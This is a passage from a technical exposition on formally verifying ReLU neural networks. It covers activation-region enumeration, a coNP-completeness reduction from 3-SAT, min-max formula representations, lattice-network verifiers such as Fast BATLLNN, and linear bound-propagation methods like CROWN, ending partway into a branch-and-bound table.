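Such networks need carefully chosen weights. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, trained two small classifiers with two inputs and counted their activation regions in the square [−1, 1]². A network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons had 91 regions, compared with the line-counting limit of 211 and over a million lists of 0s and 1s. A network with layers of 10 and 5 neurons had 41 regions, out of 32,768 lists. Consistent with these low counts, Hanin and Rolnick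 prove that, for random initial weights, the average number of regions is at most about the number of neurons raised to the power n, the number of inputs, whatever the depth. That bound is manageable for networks with two or three inputs, but not for one that takes in an image with hundreds of pixels.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a network's regions exactly is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer. #P is the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, and a fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem would imply P = NP. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the number of regions is hard in general. For some definitions of a region, they also show that an algorithm can count the regions using polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time.

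### Walking from region to region

To list the realised states without testing all 2^S candidates, an algorithm can start in one region and cross its borders. Xu and colleagues do this with a breadth-first search:

1. Evaluate the network at any input to get a first state, and write down its inequalities, one per neuron.
2. For each inequality, reverse it, keep the others, and use a linear program to check whether any input satisfies the new system.
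3. If one does, the reversed inequality marks a real border, and the region on the other side joins a queue unless the search has already found it.
4. Take the next region from the queue and repeat until the queue is empty.

In Xu and colleagues' 20-neuron example, one region has only four real borders, so 16 of its 20 inequalities are redundant. With several layers, crossing a first-layer border also changes the inequalities of later layers. For example, the inequality for g1 changes when h1 switches on. Xu and colleagues therefore define neighbours layer by layer, and two regions count as second-layer neighbours only if they share a first-layer state.

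The search solves at most one linear program per neuron for each region, so the amount of computation grows with the number of regions that exist, not the number of possible lists. The search can stop early if it finds a counterexample, but a proof for all of X requires visiting every region that X intersects.

### Visiting only the regions where N is zero

Some questions concern only the inputs with N(x) = 0, the zero level set. One example is checking a barrier certificate, a function used to prove that a moving system such as a robot never reaches an unsafe state. The set where N(x) ≥ 0 must contain all the starting points and no unsafe ones, and the system must never leave it. To show that the system can't leave, it is enough to check that the motion never points outwards at the edge of the set, where N(x) = 0.

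Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, enumerate only the regions needed for this edge. A region qualifies if the zero level set runs through its interior or along one of its faces, but not if the two touch only at a corner. The algorithm picks one input with a positive output and one with a negative output, then repeatedly halves the segment between them until it finds a qualifying region. From there it crosses only borders that contain a zero of N.

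This walk finds all the qualifying regions if the zero level set is connected. In the five-neuron network it isn't connected, because it consists of the two points −1 and 1. A walk that starts at −1 finds the region of 10110 and stops there without reaching 11001, because N is not zero at either end of the interval. Ren and colleagues point out that one connected part can be enough for a barrier certificate, since the system only has to stay inside the part where it started. A general query about N(x) ≥ 0 isn't limited to one part, so it would need a starting region on every part.

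These are some of their results:

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions found | Enumeration time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 48 | 3.64 | 3.89 |
| 2 | 96 + 96 | 348 | 772.49 | 774.27 |
| 3 | 96 + 96 | 15,558 | 18,506.32 | 19,686.48 |
| 4 | 24 + 24 | 11,522 | 22,561.19 | 22,571.44 |
| 6 | 20 | 7,087 | 18,601.99 | 19,842.22 |
| 6 | 12 + 12 | 7,728 | 31,099.56 | 31,112.56 |

The tables give no unit of time. If the figures are in seconds, the last network took more than eight and a half hours, although it has only 24 hidden neurons. Enumeration accounts for at least 93% of the total in each of these rows. In another network, with six inputs and 8 + 8 neurons, enumeration took only 46 out of 348, and checking the conditions inside the regions took most of the rest.

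The number of inputs matters more here than the number of neurons. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 32, 64, 96 or 128 neurons, the zero level set met 48, 98, 146 and 188 regions respectively, or about 1.5 per neuron. The upper bound on the total number of regions grows with the square of the number of neurons and reaches 8,257 for 128. The zero level set is a curve in this case and apparently meets only a small share of the regions, so restricting the search to it greatly reduces the count. With six inputs, the zero level set is five-dimensional, and this restriction no longer keeps the count small.

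### Why the query is coNP-complete

Could there be a much faster way to get a formula, without listing regions at all? Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt it. A yes/no problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is coNP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in coNP translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any coNP-complete problem would imply P = NP. (The NP-complete version mentioned earlier asks whether a counterexample exists, while the standard query asks whether there is none.)

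The query "is N(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the box?" is in coNP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) uses a counterexample's activation state as the proof of a "no", which avoids having to show that the counterexample's coordinates don't need too many digits. Once the state is fixed, the box, the on/off conditions and N(x) < 0 are all linear inequalities, and a computer can check in polynomial time whether they have a solution. The same argument covers robustness if the size of a change is measured as the largest change to any input or the sum of all the changes. It fails for ordinary Euclidean distance, because the constraints are no longer linear. Wurm also shows that these problems are in P if every neuron simply passes on its pre-activation, so the difficulty comes from the on/off choices.

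We can show that the query is also as hard as anything in coNP by translating the 3-SAT problem into it. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three different variables. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. This is NP-complete, so deciding whether no assignment does is coNP-complete.

Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the clause "a or b or not c", add the neuron

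ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

At inputs of 0 and 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To deal with values in between, let d(a) = a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is the distance from a to the nearer of 0 and 1. The network is then

N = −1/2 + (sum of all the clause neurons) + (sum of d over all the variables)

If some choice satisfies every clause, both sums are 0 there and N = −1/2, so the property fails. If no choice does, rounding each coordinate of any input in the box to the nearer of 0 and 1 leaves some clause false. Moving back to the original input raises each of that clause's three terms by the distance d of its variable, so the clause neuron still outputs at least 1 minus those three distances. The second sum adds the distances back, so N is at least 1/2. Therefore N ≥ 0 on the whole box exactly when the 3-SAT instance has no solution.

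The network has one hidden layer, and its weights and biases are all 1, 2 or simple fractions, up to sign. Verification can therefore be hard even for a shallow network with simple weights and biases.

### What this means for converting a network

For a min-max formula, a series of linear programs answers the query in time polynomial in the formula's length. If an algorithm could convert every network into a min-max formula in polynomial time, every query could therefore be answered in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. This would be true even if the conversion preserved only the sign of N on the box, since the query depends only on that sign. The same argument applies to any other format in which the query can be answered in polynomial time.

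Some networks, such as ReLU(x1) + … + ReLU(xS), have no short formula, whether or not P equals NP. Keeping only the sign doesn't help. The zero level set of ReLU(x1) + … + ReLU(xS) − 1 has a separate flat part for every non-empty set of positive inputs. A circuit's output can change only where one of its atoms changes, so each of these 2^S − 1 parts needs its own atom.

Yet a long formula doesn't imply a hard query, since a verifier can minimise that function on a box just by setting every input to its lowest value.

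Conversion can also be hard when a short formula exists. Suppose we replace the output of N, the network from the 3-SAT translation, with min(0, N). If the instance has no solution, the new network is zero on the whole box, and its shortest formula is "0". If a converter always finished in time polynomial in the size of the network and of its shortest formula, we could run it for the time limit that applies when that formula is "0". If it finished, its formula would answer the query, and if it didn't, the instance would have a solution. Such a converter can therefore exist only if P = NP.

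### The network as a compact circuit

A ReLU network is already a circuit, but one with weighted sums as well as maxima. Its size is roughly its number of weights. The sum of 100 ReLUs takes 100 maxima and some addition, while its flattened formula has 2¹⁰⁰ affine functions. Since no AND or OR gate can replace an addition, flattening has to move each one inside the maxima:

max(a, b) + max(c, d) = max(a + c, a + d, b + c, b + d)

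Each further maximum in the sum doubles the number of terms.

The formula also grows because a network can compute a neuron once and send its output to many others, whereas the formula must repeat its expression for each use. The net operand of the five-neuron network already contains h0 twice. In the chain of copies of t, both neurons in a layer use the whole output of the layer before, which is why 20 neurons can represent 1,024 pieces.

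*Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, 2026) uses building blocks that are smaller as networks than as flattened formulas. Each block is the larger of two sums, and each sum adds several maxima of two inputs. The first hidden layer computes these maxima, and the second compares the sums. With four maxima in each sum, the network needs nine in total. Flattening turns each sum into a maximum of up to 2⁴ = 16 affine functions, for a total of up to 32 in the block.

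In the opposite direction, a max-min formula can be converted into a ReLU network whose size is polynomial in the formula's length. Since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), the network can work through the formula two entries at a time. The task becomes difficult only if the network must also be shallow. For example, Wang and Basu had to solve a linear system with 21,953 constraints and 193,623 variables to find the weights for a network that computes the maximum of eight numbers with just two hidden layers.

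## Which questions become easy once the formula is written out?

A min-max formula makes it easy to find the smallest value of N on a set, and so to answer the standard query. Finding the largest value of the same formula is NP-hard. For a max-min formula, the largest value is easy to find and finding the smallest is NP-hard.

### One linear program per outer term

Suppose we already have N as a min-max formula with m outer terms,

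N(x) = min( T1(x), …, Tm(x) )

where each T is a maximum of affine functions. The query asks for the minimum of N over X. The order of two minimisations doesn't matter, so we can minimise each term over X separately and take the smallest of the m results. If X is a polyhedron (the solution set of finitely many linear inequalities, such as a box), each of these problems is a linear program with one extra variable t:

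minimise t, subject to x in X and a·x + b ≤ t for every affine function a·x + b in the term

The constraints keep t at or above the value of the term, and minimising pushes it down until the two are equal.

For the five-neuron network, the columns of the earlier table of net operands give four outer terms. On X = [−0.5, 1.2] the four linear programs have these solutions:

| Outer term | Minimum on X | Reached at |
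|---|---|---|
| max(−4, x + 1, 6x + 14, 5x + 9) | 11 | x = −0.5 |
| max(−4, x + 1, 5x + 4, 4x − 1) | 1.5 | x = −0.5 |
| max(−4, −4x − 1, 2, 4x − 1) | 2 | x = 0, among others |
| max(−4, −4x − 1, 4 − 5x, 1 − x) | −0.2 | x = 1.2 |

The smallest value is −0.2, so the property fails, and x = 1.2 is a counterexample. On [−0.5, 1] the last minimum rises to 0 and the others stay the same, so the property holds.

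A similar calculation finds the distance from a given input to the nearest input with N(x) ≤ 0. For each term, we minimise r subject to a·x + b ≤ 0 for every function in the term, with every coordinate of x within r of the given input. The distance is the smallest r over all the terms. For the input 0.5, the first, second and fourth terms give about 2.83, 1.5 and 0.5. The third term is never below 2, so its constraints have no solution. The distance is therefore 0.5, which agrees with the robustness limit found earlier, and we did not have to search over different radii.

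### Why the maximum is hard

A min-max formula is large only where every outer term is large at the same input. A term is large when any one of its affine functions is large, so with three functions in each of m terms, there are 3^m ways to choose one function per term.

3-SAT translates into this problem almost word for word. As in the earlier translation, each variable has an input between 0 and 1. The atom [x_k ≥ 1] stands for "variable k is true" and [x_k ≤ 0] for "variable k is false". The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the OR of [a ≥ 1], [b ≥ 1] and [c ≤ 0], which corresponds to the term

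max(a − 1, b − 1, −c)

Let F be the minimum of the terms for all the clauses. None of the affine functions exceeds 0 on the box, so F doesn't either. Its maximum is 0 if some assignment satisfies every clause, and −1/2 if none does:

- A satisfying assignment, written as 0s and 1s, makes at least one function in every term equal to 0. Then F = 0.
- Suppose F(x) > −1/2 at some x in the box. Every term then contains a function above −1/2, so every clause contains either a variable whose input is above 1/2 or a negated variable whose input is below 1/2. Calling a variable true when its input is above 1/2, and false otherwise, satisfies every clause.
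- So if no assignment works, F is at most −1/2 everywhere. It equals −1/2 at the centre of the box, where every input is 1/2.

Maximising a min-max formula is therefore NP-hard, even if an error of up to 0.2 is acceptable. The formula used to prove this is short, with only three affine functions per clause.

Negating F gives a max-min formula, the maximum of terms such as min(1 − a, 1 − b, c). The answer to the standard query "is −F(x) − 1/4 ≥ 0 on the whole box?" is yes exactly when the 3-SAT instance has no solution. So verification can still be coNP-complete when only a max-min formula is available.

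### The same pattern in Boolean logic

Logicians know this asymmetry from formulas over true/false variables. An AND of ORs is always true exactly when every OR contains some variable together with its negation, which is quick to check. Deciding whether it is ever true is the satisfiability problem, which is hard in general. For an OR of ANDs, it is easy to decide whether the formula is ever true and hard to decide whether it is always true.

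Unlike Boolean variables, atoms are not independent, so an OR or AND of them has to be checked with linear programs rather than by looking for a variable and its negation. An OR of atoms holds throughout X unless some input in X makes them all false. An AND of atoms holds somewhere in X if some input in X satisfies all its inequalities.

| Circuit | Is it true everywhere in X? | Is it true somewhere in X? |
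|---|---|---|
| AND-of-ORs (min-max) | one linear program per OR | NP-complete |
| OR-of-ANDs (max-min) | coNP-complete | one linear program per AND |

Chen and colleagues convert one form into the other by multiplying out. This always works, but 30 clauses of three functions each become 3³⁰ terms, about 200 trillion.

Snyder and Vishwanath's table of net operands avoids this step because it gives both forms. Finding the minimum or the maximum of N therefore takes one linear program per realised state. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because a network that computes F can have exponentially many realised states.

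### A single convex program for all the terms

Anderson and colleagues solve the easy direction in a more elaborate way. They find the smallest value of a min-max function over a convex set X, such as a polyhedron or a ball around an image, with a program that treats all the outer terms at once.

The first step is to choose a probability distribution over X instead of a single input, and to minimize the average value of N. The optimum stays the same because an average can't be lower than the smallest value, and a distribution can put all its weight on one worst-case input, where N is smallest. If an optimal distribution consists of finitely many points, each point with positive weight is a worst-case input. The new problem is convex because the average depends linearly on the distribution, but it has infinitely many variables.

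The second step uses a theorem from distributionally robust optimisation, the study of decisions under an uncertain probability distribution. According to this theorem, distributions with one point per outer term are enough. Let X be the ball of radius ε around an input c. The program has a weight λi, a vector xi and a number ηi for each term Ti:

minimise η1 + … + ηm, subject to

- a·xi + b·λi ≤ ηi for every affine function a·x + b in Ti
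- ‖xi − λi·c‖ ≤ ε·λi
- λ1 + … + λm = 1, with no λi negative

If we write xi = λi·zi for each positive weight λi, the second condition places zi in the ball, and the first makes ηi at least λi·Ti(zi). So the program minimises a weighted average of the terms, each evaluated at its own input zi. The average reaches its minimum when all the weight is on the term with the smallest minimum, evaluated at the input that minimises it.

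The proof that the program is exact assumes that N has a min-max form and that finitely many convex constraints define X. X must also be bounded, so that a term with weight zero can't influence the sum. The dual program, which approaches the same optimum from below, needs a Slater point, which is a feasible point that strictly satisfies the nonlinear constraints. Finally, each affine function in a term must be the largest one at some input. This condition lets Anderson and colleagues write the dual in a form that standard solvers accept. It is easy to meet, because a linear program can detect any function that violates it, and deleting that function changes nothing.

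For the ordinary query, solving the m terms one by one gives the same answer as one combined program and needs neither the Slater point nor the condition on redundant functions. An integer variable i that picks the term has only m possible values, although Anderson and colleagues reject the direct formulation that uses it as inefficient in general. Their image model has 15 terms and 784 inputs, so the choice is between one program with 11,790 variables and 15 independent programs with 785 variables each.

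The distributions become useful if the attacker has to respect a condition on averages, which Anderson and colleagues mention their program can include. In the five-neuron network, suppose an attacker may choose any distribution on [−0.5, 1] with mean 0.25. A single input would have to be 0.25, where N is 2. Putting half the weight on −0.5 and half on 1 gives an average N of (1.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75, the lowest possible. The two points belong to different outer terms, so minimising the terms separately would not find this attack.

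### Trained min-max models

Anderson and colleagues test their certificates on models they trained in min-max form from the start. In one task, the model tells handwritten 3s from 8s, and only the 3s get certificates. The min-max model has 15 outer terms of 15 affine functions each. They compare these certificates with those from α,β-CROWN, a general verifier that uses bounds with branch and bound and won the 2025 and 2026 competitions. They ran the verifier on a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the smallest such network with similar accuracy on unmodified images.

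The convex program took 0.48 seconds on average to certify one image at one radius for the min-max model, and α,β-CROWN took 3.67 seconds for the ReLU network. The min-max model also had larger certified radii. These figures compare two combinations of model and verifier, so they don't isolate the effect of the formula. Anderson and colleagues trained both models on deliberately perturbed images, but the perturbations went up to 0.05 for the min-max model and 0.3 for the ReLU network. If a complete verifier finishes, the radius it certifies depends only on the network, so larger certified radii may mean that one model was more robust. The min-max model also has about 177,000 weights and biases, compared with 79,000 for the ReLU network.

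The other example is a driving controller with four inputs, the positions and speeds of two vehicles approaching a crossing. The controller learned from 500 journeys under a hand-written policy, and its min-max function has ten terms of ten functions. Anderson and colleagues prove that the controlled vehicle brakes at every state in a four-dimensional box in which the other vehicle is approaching or inside the crossing. They also calculate the weakest possible braking at given positions and speeds of the controlled vehicle, and find that the vehicle brakes harder when it is closer or faster. The proof covers the sign of the acceleration and doesn't establish that the vehicle stops in time.

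Neither experiment converts an existing ReLU network. Anderson and colleagues leave more efficient conversions, or approximate ones, to future work.

### Two-level lattice networks

Researchers in control engineering had already used max-min networks for verification. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) studies the two-level lattice network. Its first layer computes L affine functions, and each of M fixed selector matrices picks out a group of them. A small ReLU network then computes the minimum of each group, and another computes the maximum of the M results. The two-level lattice network is an ordinary ReLU network, but the max-min formula can be read directly from its weights.

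Ferlez and Shoukry's verifier handles several outputs and any requirement expressible as linear inequalities on them. Like Ovchinnikov's construction, it cuts the input space wherever two of an output's L affine functions are equal, which takes L(L − 1)/2 cuts per output. In each resulting region, every output equals one known affine function, so a linear program can check the requirement there.

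For a fixed number of inputs, the number of regions grows only polynomially with L. It grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is consistent with the hardness of 3-SAT, where every variable needs its own input. Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using the lines or planes where the neurons switch on or off.

This result concerns the size of the network, not the complexity of the function. A deep network with exponentially many affine pieces needs an exponentially large lattice network, but a lattice network stores each affine function only once, regardless of how many separate regions there are where the network's output equals it.

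### Fast BATLLNN

The verifier in *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) gives up some generality for speed by allowing only requirements that put each output between two fixed numbers. Each output can then be checked separately by answering two questions about a max-min formula, one easy and one hard.

Checking an upper bound b is easy. The output exceeds b somewhere in X only if all the functions in one group exceed b at the same input. Fast BATLLNN solves one linear program per group, with ≥ in place of >. If a solution exists, it may solve up to L more programs to check whether the strict inequalities can also hold.

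A lower bound of a fails at x if every group contains at least one function below a. Multiplying out this condition would require trying every way to pick one function from each group, which gives 2^M combinations for M groups of two. But all these combinations use the same L conditions, one for each function, of the form "this function is below a". Each function equals a along a boundary, and the L boundaries divide the n-dimensional input space into at most about Lⁿ/n! regions. Within each region, the same functions are below a throughout, so Fast BATLLNN goes through these regions instead of the combinations.

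The row form of the five-neuron network has four groups, with one, two, four and three functions. Multiplying out gives 24 combinations. With a = 0, only eight of the functions cross zero, so there are nine intervals to inspect. Between 0.8 and 1, no function in the group {5x + 9, 4x − 1, 1 − x} is negative, so N is at least 0. Beyond 1, each of the four groups contains a negative function, so N is negative.

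The printed pseudocode for this check seems to contain an error. It discards a region if any function below a is missing from any group. According to the paper's Proposition 2, the correct test is whether each group contains at least one such function. With the groups {f1, f2} and {f2}, the printed version would discard a region in which both functions are below a, although the bound fails there. The paper doesn't show whether the actual program has the same error.

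The savings are large even with two inputs. For a lattice network with L = M = 64, the worst cases are:

| Requirement | Boundaries | Cases to examine |
|---|---|---|
| any linear output constraint (2020 verifier) | 2,016, where two functions are equal | up to 2,033,137 regions |
| lower bound (Fast BATLLNN) | 64, where a function equals the threshold | up to 2,081 regions |
| upper bound (Fast BATLLNN) | none | 64 groups |

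Ferlez and colleagues ran Fast BATLLNN on 240 randomly generated networks with two inputs and L = M ranging from 8 to 64. The largest had 16,384 neurons. With a limit of 300 seconds per query and four processor cores, it settled all 240 queries in 17 seconds. The general verifiers nnenum, PeregriNN and α,β-CROWN settled 193, 186 and 153 of them, respectively. On average over the queries, Fast BATLLNN was about 400 to 1,800 times faster, depending on the tool and the number of cores.

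The general verifiers were at a disadvantage, however, because most of them couldn't handle a network with parallel branches. Ferlez and colleagues therefore connected every minimum to the outputs of all the selector matrices and set the unwanted weights to zero, a workaround they call highly suboptimal. Even without it, a general verifier has to deal with thousands of neurons that only compute minima and maxima, which Fast BATLLNN reads directly.

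In another experiment, the number of inputs rose from 1 to 30 with L = M = 64, and no query timed out. The worst-case number of regions for 30 inputs is above 10¹⁸, so the search must have ended early or avoided the regions altogether. Each query was an upper or a lower bound, chosen at random, and many of the bounds were false. Ferlez and colleagues suspect that their method of generating networks stops producing harder ones as the number of inputs grows. With 15 inputs, some queries timed out as L increased to 512.

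The paper doesn't address how to convert a deep network into a lattice network, but it suggests that fast verification very likely justifies the conversion. Formulas can grow so quickly that this seems too optimistic for networks in general. The paper's other suggestion, to design controllers as lattice networks from the start, is more convincing.

*Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) extends this idea to the states that a linear system can reach under such a controller. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) cites Fast BATLLNN and also analyzes crossing hyperplanes, but for control barrier functions.

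The annual competition includes a benchmark of lattice networks called tllverifybench. Fast BATLLNN entered the competition in 2023, and its developers explained in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) that it could compete only on this benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools, and Ladner and colleagues list thirteen for 2026. Fast BATLLNN is on neither list, but general verifiers still compete on the lattice benchmark.

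In 2025 work on converting existing networks, Preto and Finger found that the number of non-empty regions rose quickly as they widened the layers of random networks. They expect scaling problems with real networks, which are often larger, and propose approximate representations to address this. A verifier could use an approximate formula in a proof only if it also had a bound on the formula's error.

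### Formula or list of regions?

With a plain list of activation regions, we can also answer the query by solving one linear program per region, as in the complete method from the first section. We can find the maximum with the same number of linear programs. So a list makes both directions easy, while a formula in one form does not.

For a network not designed as a formula, the list is often more compact than the formula. Xu and colleagues' network with 20 neurons has 91 regions in its square, so the list needs 91 affine functions and 1,820 inequalities. The formula over the same states has 91² = 8,281 affine functions before merging, and each linear program may have 91 constraints instead of 20. Anyone who found the states by walking through the regions already has the list, so writing out the formula for a single query would be extra work.

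The list also gives the slope of N at each point. Ren and colleagues need the slope for barrier certificates, because whether a system moves outwards at the boundary depends on the slope there. A formula contains the slope too, but finding it requires working out which of the formula's functions is active at that point.

A formula can be better if it has far fewer outer terms than the network has regions, because one term may cover many regions. This is how Fast BATLLNN can check an upper bound on a network of 16,384 neurons with 64 groups. Removing redundant parts can also shorten a formula. In the five-neuron network, the second outer term is never above the first, so the first can go. Three of the remaining functions are never the largest in their term at any input. Without them, the formula is

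N(x) = min( max(−4, x + 1, 5x + 4), max(−4x − 1, 2, 4x − 1), max(−4, 1 − x, 4 − 5x) )

which needs three linear programs, compared with eight for the list of regions.

This kind of cleaning compares two terms, or the functions within one term, and needs only linear programs. But deciding whether a term is redundant given all the others is NP-hard. If we include the constant −1/4 as an extra outer term in the 3-SAT formula F, the new term makes a difference only if F rises above −1/4 somewhere in the box, which happens exactly when the clauses have a solution. The shortest formula may therefore be infeasible to find even when a longer one is already written out.

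The affine functions in a formula don't need region constraints. A list of affine pieces has to record that −4 applies only where x ≤ −5 or x ≥ 5, because otherwise every input would look like a counterexample. In the formula, −4 is one term of a maximum, and another term is larger when −5 < x < 5, so −4 doesn't affect the value there.

The formula and the list can both be reused when X changes, which gives them an advantage over a verifier that starts from scratch each time. Ferlez and colleagues have such repeated queries in mind, since proving that a controlled system stays safe can require many separate checks of the same controller. If a formula has 15 outer terms, checking a thousand different input sets takes 15,000 linear programs, but the formula has to be derived only once.

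Some changes to the question preserve the form of the formula. Adding an affine function to N adds it to every function in the formula, and multiplying N by a positive number multiplies every function by that number. A negative factor exchanges the maxima and minima, which turns an easy query into a hard one. Adding two outputs requires multiplying out their formulas, so the formula may give no advantage for checking a requirement on a sum of several outputs. A list of regions that covers all the outputs avoids this expansion, because the requirement changes only the function that each linear program minimises.

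## How do verifiers that compute bounds differ from the exact formula?

Most leading verifiers compute a lower bound on N over X without writing out a formula or a list of regions. Computing the bound can take just a few passes through the network, even when the exact formula would have billions of terms.

The five-neuron network on X = [−0.9, 0.9] is a good test case. Its true minimum is 0.1, reached at both ends of the interval, so N(x) ≥ 0 holds on X by a small margin.

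### Interval bounds

The simplest method computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. For x between −0.9 and 0.9, h0 lies between 9.1 and 10.9. The pre-activations of h1 and h2 both lie between −2.5 and 6.5, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 6.5.

With these ranges, g1 = −5 + h0 − h1 can be as low as −5 + 9.1 − 6.5 = −2.4 and as high as 5.9, and g2 has the same range. Since both ranges include negative numbers, both second-layer neurons could be off, and the lower bound on N is −4.

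No input in X produces a value near −4. The lowest value in the interval for g1 combines h0 = 9.1, which requires x = −0.9, with h1 = 6.5, which requires x = 0.9. Intervals bound each neuron separately and don't track how the neurons vary together.

### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps x as a variable and describes each unstable ReLU with linear inequalities. If the pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then y = ReLU(z) satisfies

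- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last inequality places y on or below the chord, the straight line between the ends of the ReLU's graph at z = l and z = u. The three inequalities define a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph over this range. Minimising N subject to all these inequalities is a linear program.

The chord for h1 is 6.5(5x + 4.5)/9, or about 3.61x + 3.25, and the chord for h2 is about 3.25 − 3.61x. Raising h1 or h2 can only lower N, so the relaxed output is lowest when both lie on their chords. This gives g1 = 1.75 − 2.61x and g2 = 1.75 + 2.61x. Near x = 0 both are positive and sum to 3.5, so the relaxed output is −4 + 3.5 = −0.5. This is the minimum of the linear program, and it is too low to certify the property.

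At x = −0.9 and x = 0.9 the relaxed output is 0.1, which is exact because the chords meet the ReLUs at the ends of their ranges. The error is in the middle of the interval, where N is really 2, so the triangle relaxation fails here because of inputs at which the network satisfies the property by the largest margin.

### What the chord replaces in the formula

With one hidden layer, we can see exactly which part of the max-min formula the triangle keeps. Separate the neurons by the sign of their output weight:

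N(x) = c + Σ a_i · ReLU(z_i) − Σ b_j · ReLU(y_j)

where c is a constant, all the a's and b's are positive, and the pre-activations z_i and y_j are affine in x. The formula is then

N(x) = max over μ of min over τ of [c + Σ a_i · μ_i · z_i − Σ b_j · τ_j · y_j]

Fixing μ gives a lower bound on N, since no term in a maximum can exceed the maximum. This bound is a minimum of affine functions, so it is concave and takes its smallest value over a box at one of the corners. However, a box over n inputs has 2ⁿ corners. We could instead minimise the affine function for each τ separately, but the number of these functions doubles with every unstable neuron in the second sum.

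Bounding methods avoid both searches by replacing each −max(0, y) with the negated chord. With s = u/(u − l), the replacement is −s · y + s · l. This is a weighted average of the two options −y and 0, with weights s and 1 − s, lowered by s · |l| so that it never exceeds the smaller option anywhere in the range. The entire bound is then a single affine function of x. It reaches its minimum over a box when each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit.

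The entries of μ can take any value between 0 and 1 here, because max(0, z) ≥ αz for every α in that range. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues compare how earlier methods choose α in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. Fast-Lin takes α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the chord. DeepPoly and an adaptive version of CROWN take α = 0 if |l| ≥ |u| and α = 1 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the two lines. A later method, α-CROWN, searches for good values of α by gradient ascent.

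The earlier example N(x) = 1 + 2ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x) shows how much the choice can matter. On [−1, 4] its minimum is −1, at x = 2. The chord for ReLU(x) is 0.8x + 0.8, so the lower bound is the smallest value of 0.2 − 0.8x + 2α(x − 2) on the interval:

| Method | α | Lower bound on N |
|---|---|---|
| α fixed at 1 | 1 | −5 |
| DeepPoly's rule | 0 | −3 |
| Fast-Lin's rule | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| best possible α | 0.4 | −1.4 |
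| triangle relaxation | – | −1.4 |
| exact minimum | – | −1 |

Fast-Lin's rule happens to find the best α, but with one hidden layer, the best α always gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation. The linear program minimises over x the maximum over α of an expression that is affine in each variable, so the minimax theorem lets us swap the minimum and the maximum.

The remaining gap of 0.4 comes from the chord, which is 2.4 at x = 2, while ReLU(2) = 2. So the triangle keeps the whole maximum over μ and is inexact only because chords replace the minimum over τ. If no unstable neuron has a negative output weight, there is no minimum to replace and the bound is exact, however many pieces N has. For an upper bound on N, the minimum over τ stays and chords replace the maximum over μ.

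### Linear bound propagation in deeper networks

CROWN and similar methods extend this to deeper networks by working backwards from the output. They write N as an affine function of the last hidden layer's neurons, then replace each neuron with a line in terms of its pre-activation. They use the lower line αz if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the chord if it is negative. Substituting the previous layer's weights gives an affine function of that layer's neurons, and the process repeats until only the inputs remain. Each chord depends on the range of its neuron's pre-activation, so the method first computes bounds for the hidden neurons in the same way, layer by layer.

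The net operand assigns its μs and τs by a similar rule but treats each path separately, whereas the backward pass adds up a neuron's coefficients over all paths before choosing a line. In the five-neuron network, the backward pass starts from N ≥ −4 + g1 + g2, with α = 1 for both neurons. Substituting the first layer gives 6 − h1 − h2, because h0 raises g1 and lowers g2 by the same amount and so cancels. Interval bounds can't use this cancellation. With the chords for h1 and h2, the bound is 6 − 3.25 − 3.25 = −0.5, the same as the triangle's, and no other choice of α improves it.

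Many fast propagation methods amount to solving the triangle's linear program with some of its inequalities left out, so choosing better bounding lines alone can't make their bounds tighter than that program's. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues credit this observation to Salman and colleagues, who called this limit the "convex relaxation barrier".

### Which parts of the formula can be left out?

Another way to get a bound is to write out only part of the exact formula. Take the min-max form,

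N(x) = min over τ of max over μ of P(μ, τ, x)

Dropping some μ terms can only lower each maximum, which gives a lower bound on N. Dropping some τ terms can only raise the minimum, which gives an upper bound. The same is true of the max-min form.

A proof that N(x) ≥ 0 on X can therefore use any selection of μ, but its list of τ must include every state that occurs in X. By the saddle inequality, including those states is enough.

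For the five-neuron network on [−0.9, 0.9], keeping only the state 11111 for μ gives

min(5x + 4, 2, 4 − 5x)

The smallest value is −0.5, which is a valid but inconclusive lower bound. Adding the states 10110 and 11001 to μ's list raises the minimum to its true value of 0.1. If we keep every μ but only 11111 for τ, the formula becomes

max(−4x − 1, 2, 4x − 1)

which is never below 2 on X. This is an upper bound on N at each input. A verifier that mistook it for a lower bound would certify N(x) ≥ 2, even though N(0.9) = 0.1. Dropping states from both lists can make the value too high or too low.

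When some μ terms are missing, the min-max and max-min forms may no longer agree, so the order of min and max matters. The min-max form then gives a lower bound at least as high as the max-min form's, and it is also the form that is easy to minimise.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can split an unstable neuron into its on and off cases and bound N in each one. For the five-neuron network, splitting h1 and then h2 completes the proof:

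| Case | Inputs covered | Lower bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
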